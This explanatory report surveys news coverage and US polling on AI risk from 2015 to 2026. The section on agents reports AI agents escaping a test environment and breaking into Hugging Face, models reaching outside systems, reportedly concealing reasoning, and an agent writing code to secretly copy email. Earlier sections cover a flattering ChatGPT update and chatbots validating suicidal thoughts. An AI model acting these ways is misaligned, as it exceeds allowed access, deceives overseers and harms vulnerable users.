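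North American news organisations cover AI more negatively than those in China, India and the Middle East, but they also cover most other subjects more negatively. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 12 English-language news organisations across these regions between January 2022 and September 2024. About 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. Among North American articles not mainly about AI, 41% were negative. North American articles about AI were also more likely to carry a cautionary message, but the gap fell from 15 percentage points to 5 when the researchers accounted for each article's tone.

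This adjustment probably removes too much, since an article that warns about AI is negative partly because of the warning. The comparison articles are better evidence, but they aren't a perfect sample of other news. They came from the same search, which also picked up passing mentions of AI and false matches such as "Air India". Even so, a European or Asian reader of the American press should allow for its general pessimism before concluding that Americans have learned something alarming about AI.

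All three collections end by October 2024. On 22 October that year, a mother in Florida filed the first widely reported lawsuit linking a chatbot to a teenager's suicide, so the studies show almost nothing about chatbot dependence as a public issue. They also end before most of the political fights over data centres. The "human–computer interaction" category, which includes over-reliance on AI, was the least common of the seven in the six-country study, but it probably no longer is.

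### Chatbots that people confide in

Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son had formed an intense attachment to one of the chatbots before he died. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had validated their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. More families sued that autumn. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others.

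These cases revived the older complaint that social media companies optimise for engagement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users and agreed with nearly everything they said. The company explained that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. People like agreement when they press the button, much as they click on a rant they later say they didn't want. Unlike a news feed, a chatbot also replies to its user personally, so the user might call it a friend. When OpenAI replaced an older model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought it back for paying customers.

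OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million users, that is around 1.2 million people a week. The figure does not show how many of them felt worse because of ChatGPT, since people in despair may turn to a chatbot for the same reason they call a helpline.

It is also hard to tell whether chatbots make people lonely or dependent. In a four-week experiment with 981 people by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have used it more. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) cites studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness and symptoms of depression, as well as reports of users whose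 delusions grew as the chatbot kept agreeing with them. Chatbots could plausibly have small benefits for many people and still seriously harm a few.

Chatbot dependence became a political issue quickly because it fits every part of Entman's definition of a frame. It has an identifiable victim, a company to blame and familiar remedies, such as age limits. In October 2025, California passed a law that requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s the following month.

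### Electricity bills and first jobs

Environmental harm was the rarest of the six categories in the 27-country study. The issue grew as companies built larger data centres. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and would use about 945 by 2030. These figures include data centres that store email or stream films.

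Popular discussion often turned concern about AI's electricity use into guilt about individual questions. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, twenty prompts a day use about a twentieth of the energy needed to boil a litre of water. The figure excludes training the model, and a long task by an agent uses far more. Still, someone worried about the climate could save much more electricity elsewhere at home.

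People who live near data centres have a better reason to complain. In the grid region that stretches from New Jersey to Illinois, the price of reserving generating capacity rose from $29 to $270 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2025. The region's independent monitor blamed data centres for most of the cost. Capacity is only one part of a household's bill, but politicians noticed the increase. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres, and Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, wanted to let local governments block them. People who sign a petition against a data centre may care about noise, water or the view, and have no opinion about AI.

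Fear of job loss was much older, but earlier stories were often about drivers and factory workers rather than office workers. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. That August, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford published the first version of an analysis of American payroll records. They found that since late 2022, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work.

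The gap is relative, so it can widen when exposed jobs disappear or when other jobs grow. Interest rates also rose in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The Stanford researchers compared workers within the same company, which accounts for a company-wide downturn but not for a decision to stop hiring programmers specifically. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption in the overall mix of American jobs. Both results can be right, since young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce.

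### The call to ban superintelligence

Extinction also returned to the headlines in 2025. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and several colleagues published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon escapes human control. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies train AI systems rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose what goals a system ends up with. They think a system far more capable than people would pursue its own goals, and that humanity would be very unlikely to survive. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2014, but he was much less certain of the outcome and, unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, did not call for a worldwide halt to AI development.

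In October, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Unlike the 2023 statement on extinction risk, it proposed a specific policy. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Their varied backgrounds made it harder to describe fear of superintelligence as a concern of one political side or one community in California.

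Critics answered with the distraction argument. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a "dramatic resurgence" of such claims and cites Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, who think the story of a takeover hides the power a few companies already have. The paper also separates observable dangers from speculative ones, although a speculative danger can become observable.

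### When companies' own agents reached outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks escaped their testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the models' actions were unintended and resulted from their attempts to solve the test. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models reached outside systems during tests after somebody mistakenly connected the models to the internet.

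Employees then warned the public in unusually blunt terms. In September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios later spoke to more than two dozen sources about unreleased models. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* repeats the sources' claim that some of these models showed signs of concealing their reasoning, but outsiders can't check this.

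Amodei published an essay that month, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he asked for slower development, stronger security standards and more cooperation between companies. According to Rai's summary in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, he warned that a more capable group of agents with similar faults might take over large parts of the internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthis and colleagues, using interviews and texts from 2018 to 2024, had already identified whether to slow down or speed up AI as one of the central debates. But now the head of a leading AI company was making the case for slowing down with an example from the previous summer.

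These incidents made loss of control a news event, in a limited sense. Reporters could cite a date, a company whose computers the agents had entered and a technical report by the company responsible. In September, a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. That definition requires neither superintelligence nor extinction. In November, Stuart Russell told an audience in Delhi that "significant loss of control events" were already happening.

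OpenAI detected the activity and stopped it, though only after the break-in, and the damage was small compared with what Amodei described. An incident like this shows that agents can act far outside their instructions and that safeguards can fail. The more serious danger, that a future system could keep people from ever regaining control, is still a forecast. Amodei's warning has a deadline, between March and September 2027, and can turn out to be wrong.

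People are also using the term "loss of control" more loosely. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. That is about 340 in a month, so most must have been minor. The period also includes the disclosures about Hugging Face, which probably encouraged people to report similar cases. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written code to secretly copy outgoing email but had never run it. Hindustan Times describes this in an article about loss of control, although no loss of control had occurred.

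The word "rogue" caused a separate argument. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word makes good headlines but misleadingly gives software human traits. The word also shifts blame from the company to the software, a problem that Gebru and colleagues had raised in 2023. But the objection can go too far, because OpenAI had not told its agents to break into Hugging Face, and tighter security around a test doesn't explain why the agents tried to get past it.

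Some critics accused OpenAI and Anthropic of hyping the scares while arguing for rules that only giant companies could afford, according to Hussain (2026) in *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?*. But Anthropic also listed "existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its share offering, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. This is some evidence against the accusation, because a prospectus partly serves to protect a company from lawsuits by investors who lose money, although lawyers also list dangers that they consider remote. The same article notes that Anthropic's proposed safety law would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage were at stake, which fits Ryan Calo's point that hypothetical dangers cost companies less than present ones.

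By November people were blaming AI for computer failures without evidence. After failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the American aviation authority, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on Fox News that a contact in the technology industry suspected "SI", meaning superintelligence. Mullin also said he was 98% certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug. Older images of AI were also still in use, and Tom's Hardware asked under its headline about worried employees whether this was the beginning of Skynet.

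Politicians proposed very different remedies. The White House got leading technology executives to promise to "self-police". Sanders proposed 20-year prison terms for anyone caught developing superintelligence, and a Democratic congresswoman also called for a ban. The leaders of Finland and Norway asked for mandatory tests before release and a law against selling systems that fail them. Sam Altman told the United Nations Security Council that people might lose control of advanced AI and that a single company or country could use it to dominate others. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that unsafe labs should shut down but called the fears a distraction and no reason for regulation.

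### Counting the news of 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often news stories in 2026 framed AI as a danger. The closest measure for 2025 is in a finance paper, *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026). Shen searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles for those that contained both a term for AI and a term for risk or uncertainty. Such articles rose from 0.31% of everything the newspaper published in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with the steepest growth after 2022.

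The 25-fold increase overstates the growth in warnings, though it is too large to dismiss. An article can contain both terms without connecting them, and "risk" is a common word in a financial newspaper, so an article about an AI company's shares could easily be counted. Shen sorted the articles into 18 topics and read the 20 most typical of each. In four topics, three or fewer of the 20 discussed a danger from AI.

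Shen then matched the remaining topics to the same MIT categories that Allaham and colleagues used. Privacy, misinformation, malicious use and socioeconomic harm got some weight, but discrimination and AI system safety got none. The newspaper did run at least one article on loss of control, about a "godfather of AI" who still fears human extinction. The software compares each topic's 50 most typical words with each category's definition and discards weak matches, so it can miss a danger that comes up in scattered articles.

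Social media data for 2025 are no better for this purpose. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tracks Reddit posts about AI companies until December 2025. Negative posts about OpenAI became more common and neutral ones less common, while positive posts about Anthropic overtook negative ones in October. People may have been reacting to a disappointing new model or a higher price, and the sentiment scores don't separate such complaints from fear.

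A useful count for 2026 would have to separate reports of incidents from predictions of catastrophe, which none of the existing category lists does. In the 27-country study, an article about agents that left a test environment and an article about the end of humanity could both be classed as "existential". If that category grew after July, the researchers could not tell whether newspapers were printing more predictions of disaster or had covered a break-in.

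## How worried the public is: surveys from 2015 to 2026

Pollsters asked Americans about AI in nearly every month from January to October 2026. Between 39% and 57% took a negative view, depending on the poll. Much of that spread comes from how the questions were worded, so the best way to tell whether worry has grown is to follow one question over several years.

### The longest series

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, has the longest yearly series on general concern about AI. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table compares results from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) with those from a yearly Bentley University and Gallup survey, described in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

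| Year | More concerned (Pew) | Equally both (Pew) | More excited (Pew) | AI does more harm than good (Bentley-Gallup) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 40% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | not given |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 31% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 39% |

Concern in Pew's series rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% at the beginning of August 2023, which accounts for 14 of the 15 points it has gained since 2021. It has since stayed between 50% and 52%, and changes that small could be chance even in surveys of several thousand people. Excitement had already fallen three points before concern rose. It fell five more points as concern rose, while the share who felt both equally fell ten.

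A change of wording might have exaggerated the rise. Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that in 2021 Pew introduced the question with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" rather than "artificial intelligence (AI)". "Computer programs" sounds tamer. Concern barely moved between 2021 and 2022, so if Pew changed the wording in 2022, the change made little difference. If Pew changed it in 2023, the new wording could explain some of the jump.

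Growing awareness of AI can't explain the jump by itself. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose by 7 points to 33% between the two surveys. In December 2022, people who had heard a lot were less worried (31%) than people who had heard a little (39%). Moving 7% of the population from the second group to the first would have lowered overall concern by about half a point. Instead, concern rose in both groups, by 16 points among those who had heard a lot and 19 among those who had heard a little.

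The flat trend since 2023 is harder to interpret because Pew's question measures the balance between concern and excitement, not the strength of either. Someone who was mildly uneasy about AI in 2023 and very worried in 2026 could have given the same answer both times.

No comparable American series goes back to 2015. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, 41% of Americans supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. Eurobarometer surveys found that 64% of Europeans viewed robots positively in 2014, and 61% viewed robots and AI positively in 2017. These results suggest that the killer-robot headlines of 2015 didn't turn most people against the technology, but the questions differ too much from Pew's to extend its series backwards.

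### Why other polls disagree

In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share who said AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Pew's figure hardly changed over the same years. Both organisations use large, randomly recruited panels, so the samples probably don't explain the difference, but the questions might. Pew asks how people feel about AI, while Gallup asks whether it does more harm than good. A person can get used to a technology, decide that its harms and benefits are about equal, and still feel uneasy about it.

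Both Gallup and Pew found that young adults grew more worried about AI between 2023 and 2025. In Gallup's data, the share of adults under 30 who saw more harm than good in AI rose from 30% to 36%, even though the overall share fell. Since adults under 30 are about a fifth of all adults, the share among everyone older must have dropped from roughly 43% to roughly 30%. In Pew's data, concern over the same two years rose by five points among adults under 30 and fell by seven points among those aged 50 to 64 and five among those 65 and over. The two series therefore differ mostly in how much concern fell among older Americans, with Gallup showing the larger drop.

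Reported worry depends heavily on whether people can choose a middle answer. The next table compares six surveys from 2026. Roser also used four of them, but not the two by YouGov (2026), whose March poll was for the *Economist*.

| Survey | Question | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Feelings about AI's increased use in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | Does AI do more harm or more good? | 39% | 52% | 9% |
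| YouGov, March | Effects on society, from "entirely negative" to "entirely positive" | 47% | 27% | 16% |
| YouGov, 31 March to 2 April | Effects on society, from "very negative" to "very positive" | 46% | 17% | 31% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Will AI do more harm or more good in daily life? | 55% | none | 34% |
| Ipsos, October | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% | none | 42% |

In every survey, more people were negative than positive, which was Roser's main finding. He also reports that worried Americans outnumbered excited ones by more than five to one in Pew's survey, but that ratio is so high largely because Pew offered a middle answer. In the surveys that forced a choice, the ratio was about 1.5 to one. The questions differ in other ways too, but it looks as though many people who choose the middle answer would lean positive if they had to pick a side.

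YouGov's two surveys show how much answer labels matter. The surveys were less than a month apart, but the share who expected positive effects was nearly twice as high in the later one. In March, the mildest favourable answer was "mostly positive", which 12% chose. In the later survey it was "somewhat positive", which 23% chose. A person who expects a few benefits and a few problems can accept "somewhat" more easily than "mostly". The negative share was almost the same both times, so a headline based only on the positive share could have reported a sudden recovery in optimism that never happened.

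Questions about the speed of AI development can produce a false trend in the same way. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was 59% in a Fox News poll in January 2026, 63% in a Pew survey in February, 71% in a YouGov poll in May and 64% in a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Alarm therefore appears to have peaked in the spring, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. But 16% of people in Pew's survey said they weren't sure, whereas the answers in YouGov's poll add up to 100% without an unsure group. Excluding Pew's unsure respondents raises its figure to 75%, which is higher than YouGov's.

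YouGov also recruits differently, using a panel of volunteers who are paid to answer. Roser excluded polls of this kind because volunteers can give very biased results. He cites a volunteer poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its random panel, 3% agreed. Opinion on AI has changed most in this age group, so YouGov's results for it may be unreliable, although the change also appears in Pew's and Gallup's random samples.

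YouGov's repeated questions are still useful for following trends, because the same kind of volunteers answer each time. Our World in Data describes two questions that YouGov asks twice a year, about how worried workers are that machines will automate their jobs and whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. YouGov also found in February 2026 that 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, with no significant change since September 2025. At the start of April, the figure was 64%.

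### Which dangers people choose

The ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll of 9 to 13 October 2026 is the most recent of the surveys that Roser compared, and it asked about several dangers separately. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports how many people saw a "high risk" of each:

| Danger | See a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
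| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

These five do not include privacy, misinformation, bias or electricity, so their absence from the top of the table is not evidence of low concern. The question also measures how likely people think a danger is, not how much they care about it.

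Surveys that list different concerns get different top answers. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job loss. The poll also asked about building data centres, which probably made people think of their bills. Support for a data centre nearby fell from 37% to 23% if it would add $5 a month to the respondent's energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50.

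A poll's title can also suggest a comparison that the poll didn't make. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports a 2025 poll by EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago. The poll compared AI's effect on the environment with that of other industries, so it can't show that Americans worry more about AI's effect on the environment than about its effect on jobs or privacy.

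Two AI dangers entered the top ten in Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears in April 2026, the first year it asked specifically about AI. These fears could therefore have been just as common in 2025. According to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, 51.9% of 1,221 adults were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, which ranked third, behind corrupt officials and a world war. AI harming the economy ranked seventh, at 49.7%. The ranks are imprecise because third and seventh place were only 2.2 points apart, less than the margin of error, and a loved one falling seriously ill was 0.1 points behind AI in politics.

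No pollster seems to have repeated the same list of AI dangers since 2015, so claims that their ranking has changed have to rely on comparing different surveys. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, people gave the highest ratings to surveillance, fake content, cyberattacks and data privacy. In November 2021, Pew asked people who were more concerned than excited about AI to explain why. NPR's *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars* (2022) lists three of their reasons: lost jobs; surveillance, hacking and privacy; and a lack of human connection. Hacking was a familiar worry long before it topped the October 2026 list. In 2018, though, people were rating attacks that somebody carries out with AI, while the 2026 question was about AI doing the hacking.

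Repeated polling by several organizations shows that fear for jobs has grown. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Gallup asked about the next ten years and found 75% in 2023 and 2024, 73% in 2025 and 79% in 2026.

People worry less about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In YouGov's survey at the start of April, 64% of Americans expected fewer jobs in the country. Among employed people, 41% expected fewer in their own industry, and 36% were at least somewhat concerned about losing their job, hours or pay. Gallup has asked workers for years whether they fear that technology will make their job obsolete. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% do, up seven points in a year. That is double the 2017 level, according to Văn hóa's *Người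 Mỹ lo ngại về những tác động của Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, so about half of the increase since 2017 came in the last year. Pew's measure of general concern, by contrast, had stopped rising by then.

Worry about privacy is at least as common. In 2023, 53% of Americans told Pew that AI did more to hurt than help people keep their information private. In February 2026, 71% expected AI to make their own information less secure (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The 18-point difference doesn't measure a trend, because only the second question was about the future.

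Recent rankings rarely include algorithmic bias as an option, though it was prominent in the news a few years earlier. People don't seem to think the problem is solved. In the April survey, 56% trusted AI "not much" or "not at all" to make unbiased decisions, and 32% trusted it a fair amount or more. Many respondents may have been thinking of politically slanted chatbots rather than hiring software.

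Loss of control ranks high when pollsters ask what the government should do. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll in which about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority. About as many said the same of protecting workers. It is easy to agree, since hardly anyone would prefer AI outside human control. In *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a truck driver gave the Associated Press a more revealing answer. He worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take his job, but he also brought up the *Terminator* because "people relate to that".

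### Party and age

Pew's overall figure has been flat since 2023, but groups within it have moved sharply in opposite directions. The table gives the share of each group that was more concerned than excited. The figures by age come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The figures for each party include independents who lean towards it.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
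|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

In 2023, Republicans were 13 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI, but by 2026 they were seven points less likely. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, among whom concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, among whom it fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties changed little.

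The most likely explanation is Donald Trump's return to the presidency in 2025 and his enthusiasm for AI. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI well. In February 2026, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. Some people who say they are concerned about AI may partly be giving their opinion of the president. But Republicans' concern had already fallen four points between 2023 and 2024, so his return can't explain all of the change.

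The gap between Democrats and Republicans varies by risk. In the October poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk of greater inequality. The gap was much smaller for the risk of people losing the ability to decide for themselves, which 68% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans rated as high. Majorities of both parties saw a high risk of hacking and job loss. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious" in September. The parties may disagree more about how severe a problem is than about whether it exists.

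Young adults used to be the least worried age group, but on several measures they are now the most worried. In the October poll, 65% of Americans under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and over. In Gallup's survey, the share of adults under 30 who saw more harm than good in AI rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. On Pew's main question, though, people 65 and over were still slightly more likely to be concerned, perhaps because the question is about AI in daily life and young people already use chatbots often.

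Expectations about jobs are one plausible reason for the change among young adults. The share of adults under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose by 12 points in two years in Pew's surveys and by 13 points in one year in Gallup's. But in May 2026, YouGov found that young adults were more likely than older ones both to expect economic gains that benefit everyone and to worry about the jobs they depend on. Also, by 2026, people aged 25 to 29 in 2021 had left the under-30 group and those aged 13 to 17 had joined it, so some of the rise may come from newcomers rather than from anyone changing their mind.

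Familiarity with AI doesn't reliably make people more comfortable with it. In Chapman's survey, 46% of weekly users feared AI's effect on politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it. Knowing the technology better may make users less afraid, or people who were already less afraid may be more likely to use it. Nationally, use and worry have grown together. Chatbot use rose from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026, and Quinnipiac University Poll's March 2026 survey, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that Americans' views of AI had soured as they used it more.

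### Other countries

Americans were among the most worried about AI in the 25 countries where Pew asked its question in 2025. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that the median share who were more concerned than excited was 34%. The share was about half in the United States and Italy, and 16% in South Korea.

The same pattern appeared well before ChatGPT. For the 2019 World Risk Poll, interviewers in 142 countries asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people over the next 20 years. In North America, 47% expected mostly harm, compared with 9% in China. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a newer Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West".

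Wealth doesn't fully explain the differences, since South Korea is rich and uses a lot of AI. People in fast-growing economies may expect new technology to improve their lives because it recently has. The North American press is also more negative about most subjects, as Piper and Pearman found. Some of the differences come from how the surveys are conducted. People in some countries avoid the ends of a rating scale, translators have to find equivalents for words like "concerned", and online surveys in poorer countries mostly reach better-educated people in cities.

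Europeans' views have been steadier than Americans'. The 2024 Eurobarometer found that 62% had a positive view of robots and AI at work, close to the 61% in 2017, when the question was broader. A survey question about robots and work may make people think of factory machines, while Pew's question about daily life is more likely to make them think of chatbots.

### Whether news coverage raised concern

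The jump in Pew's series coincided with the surge in AI news after ChatGPT's release. Pew did its December 2022 survey within weeks of the release, before most of the coverage, and its August 2023 survey after the open letters and Hinton's resignation. The polling company Ipsos found a similar rise across about 30 countries. The share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose from 39% in late 2021 to 52% in mid-2023, and was 53% in 2025.

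Personal experience of chatbots can't explain much of the 14-point rise in concern among Americans. Only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, so concern among these users would have had to rise by almost 80 points to account for the whole increase. Most of the people who became more concerned must have been reacting to something they had heard, whether from a colleague, a video or a newspaper.

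The idea that coverage drives concern fits the years since 2023 less well. Shen found that articles mentioning both AI and risk kept growing as a share of the *Wall Street Journal* until 2025, yet Pew's figure stayed level and Gallup's fell. Republicans became less concerned over the same period. Perhaps news has a large effect on people who have barely thought about a subject and little effect on those who have made up their minds. That would explain both the jump in concern and Pew's level figure afterward, but so would other explanations, including the shock of the technology itself.

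With only one survey before the surge and one after it, we can't tell which month's news mattered, or whether concern rose before the coverage did. National totals also have the same weakness as McCombs and Shaw's comparison, because they don't show whether the people who read the most about AI changed the most. Concern rose slightly more among people who had heard only a little about AI, the opposite of what we would expect if news simply made people more worried. But people could have moved between those groups between surveys, so even this comparison is weak. A better study would interview the same people every month and record what they read and watched.

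The agent incidents of 2026 could have provided a clearer test, but Pew finished its latest survey on 28 June, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The polls from September and October asked different questions, so the 73% who saw a high risk of AI hacking in October can't be compared with a figure from before the break-in.

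## Extinction risk in surveys: belief and priority

Polls taken between January and July 2023 found that anywhere from 4% to 61% of Americans feared or expected extinction from AI. Opinion can't have changed that much in six months, but the questions differed. Some pollsters asked whether people worried about extinction. Others asked whether people thought it was likely, whether they agreed with a statement about it, or whether they considered AI its most likely cause.

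The same person can count as a believer in AI extinction risk in one poll but not in another, depending on the question. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity during her grandchildren's lives. She would say yes if a pollster asked whether this worries her, but no if asked whether it is likely. She also considers nuclear war a more likely cause of extinction, and she bases her vote on rent.

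### The wordings side by side

Monmouth University (2023) asked the same question about worry in 2015 and 2023. YouGov has repeated a similar question since April 2023. That month Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled 2,444 US adults and asked about worry and likelihood separately. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which asked 1,099 adults whether they agreed with statements about AI. The most recent poll, published in the magazine The Argument as *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), surveyed 3,008 registered voters.

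| Measure | Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | Monmouth University, spring 2015 | AI machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race" | 44% very or somewhat worried |
| Worry | Monmouth University, January 2023 | Same wording | 55% very or somewhat worried |
| Worry | YouGov, April 2023 | "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
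| Agreement | Anthis and colleagues, May to July 2023 | "AI is likely to cause human extinction" | 47.9% agree |
| Likelihood | YouGov, April 2023 | Extinction from AI, no time limit | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| Likelihood | The Argument, May and June 2026 | Extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
| Likelihood | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction from AI within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
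| Likelihood | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction from AI within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Comparison | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | The single likeliest cause of human extinction | 4% choose AI |

Writers often lose these distinctions when they repeat the figures. The day after Monmouth released its 2023 results, Stein-Perlman (2023) wrote in *The public supports regulating AI for safety* that 55% "say" AI could eventually pose an existential threat. But the 55% were those who were worried about such a threat, and some of those who were "not too worried" may also have thought it possible. Business Insider described the 61% in a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll as the share who see an existential threat to humanity, then a few lines later wrote of risks to "civilization", which could collapse and leave survivors.

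### Worry about extinction since 2015

Between the two Monmouth polls, the share of respondents who were very worried rose from 16% to 25%, and the total share who were worried rose by 11 points. Chance would not easily produce a rise that large, even with the 2023 poll's margin of error of 5.7 points. The second poll took place in late January 2023, before the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement, so those warnings can't explain the rise. ChatGPT might explain it, since 60% of respondents had heard of such products.

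The same polls show that people became more afraid of extinction but not more pessimistic about AI in general. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good was 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023, and the share who thought it would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%.

Most of the increase came from people aged 35 and over. According to Monmouth University, 42% of adults under 35 were worried in 2015, compared with 43% of those aged 35 to 54 and 49% of those 55 and over. In 2023, the figures were 46%, 55% and 61%. The samples for each age group are small, but the pattern doesn't fit the idea that people worry because they have heard a lot about AI. Awareness grew fastest among the young, and in both years people who had heard a lot were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing. In 2015, worry was also much more common among people with no more than a high school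 education (54%) than among college graduates (28%), who were presumably more likely to have come across Bostrom's argument.

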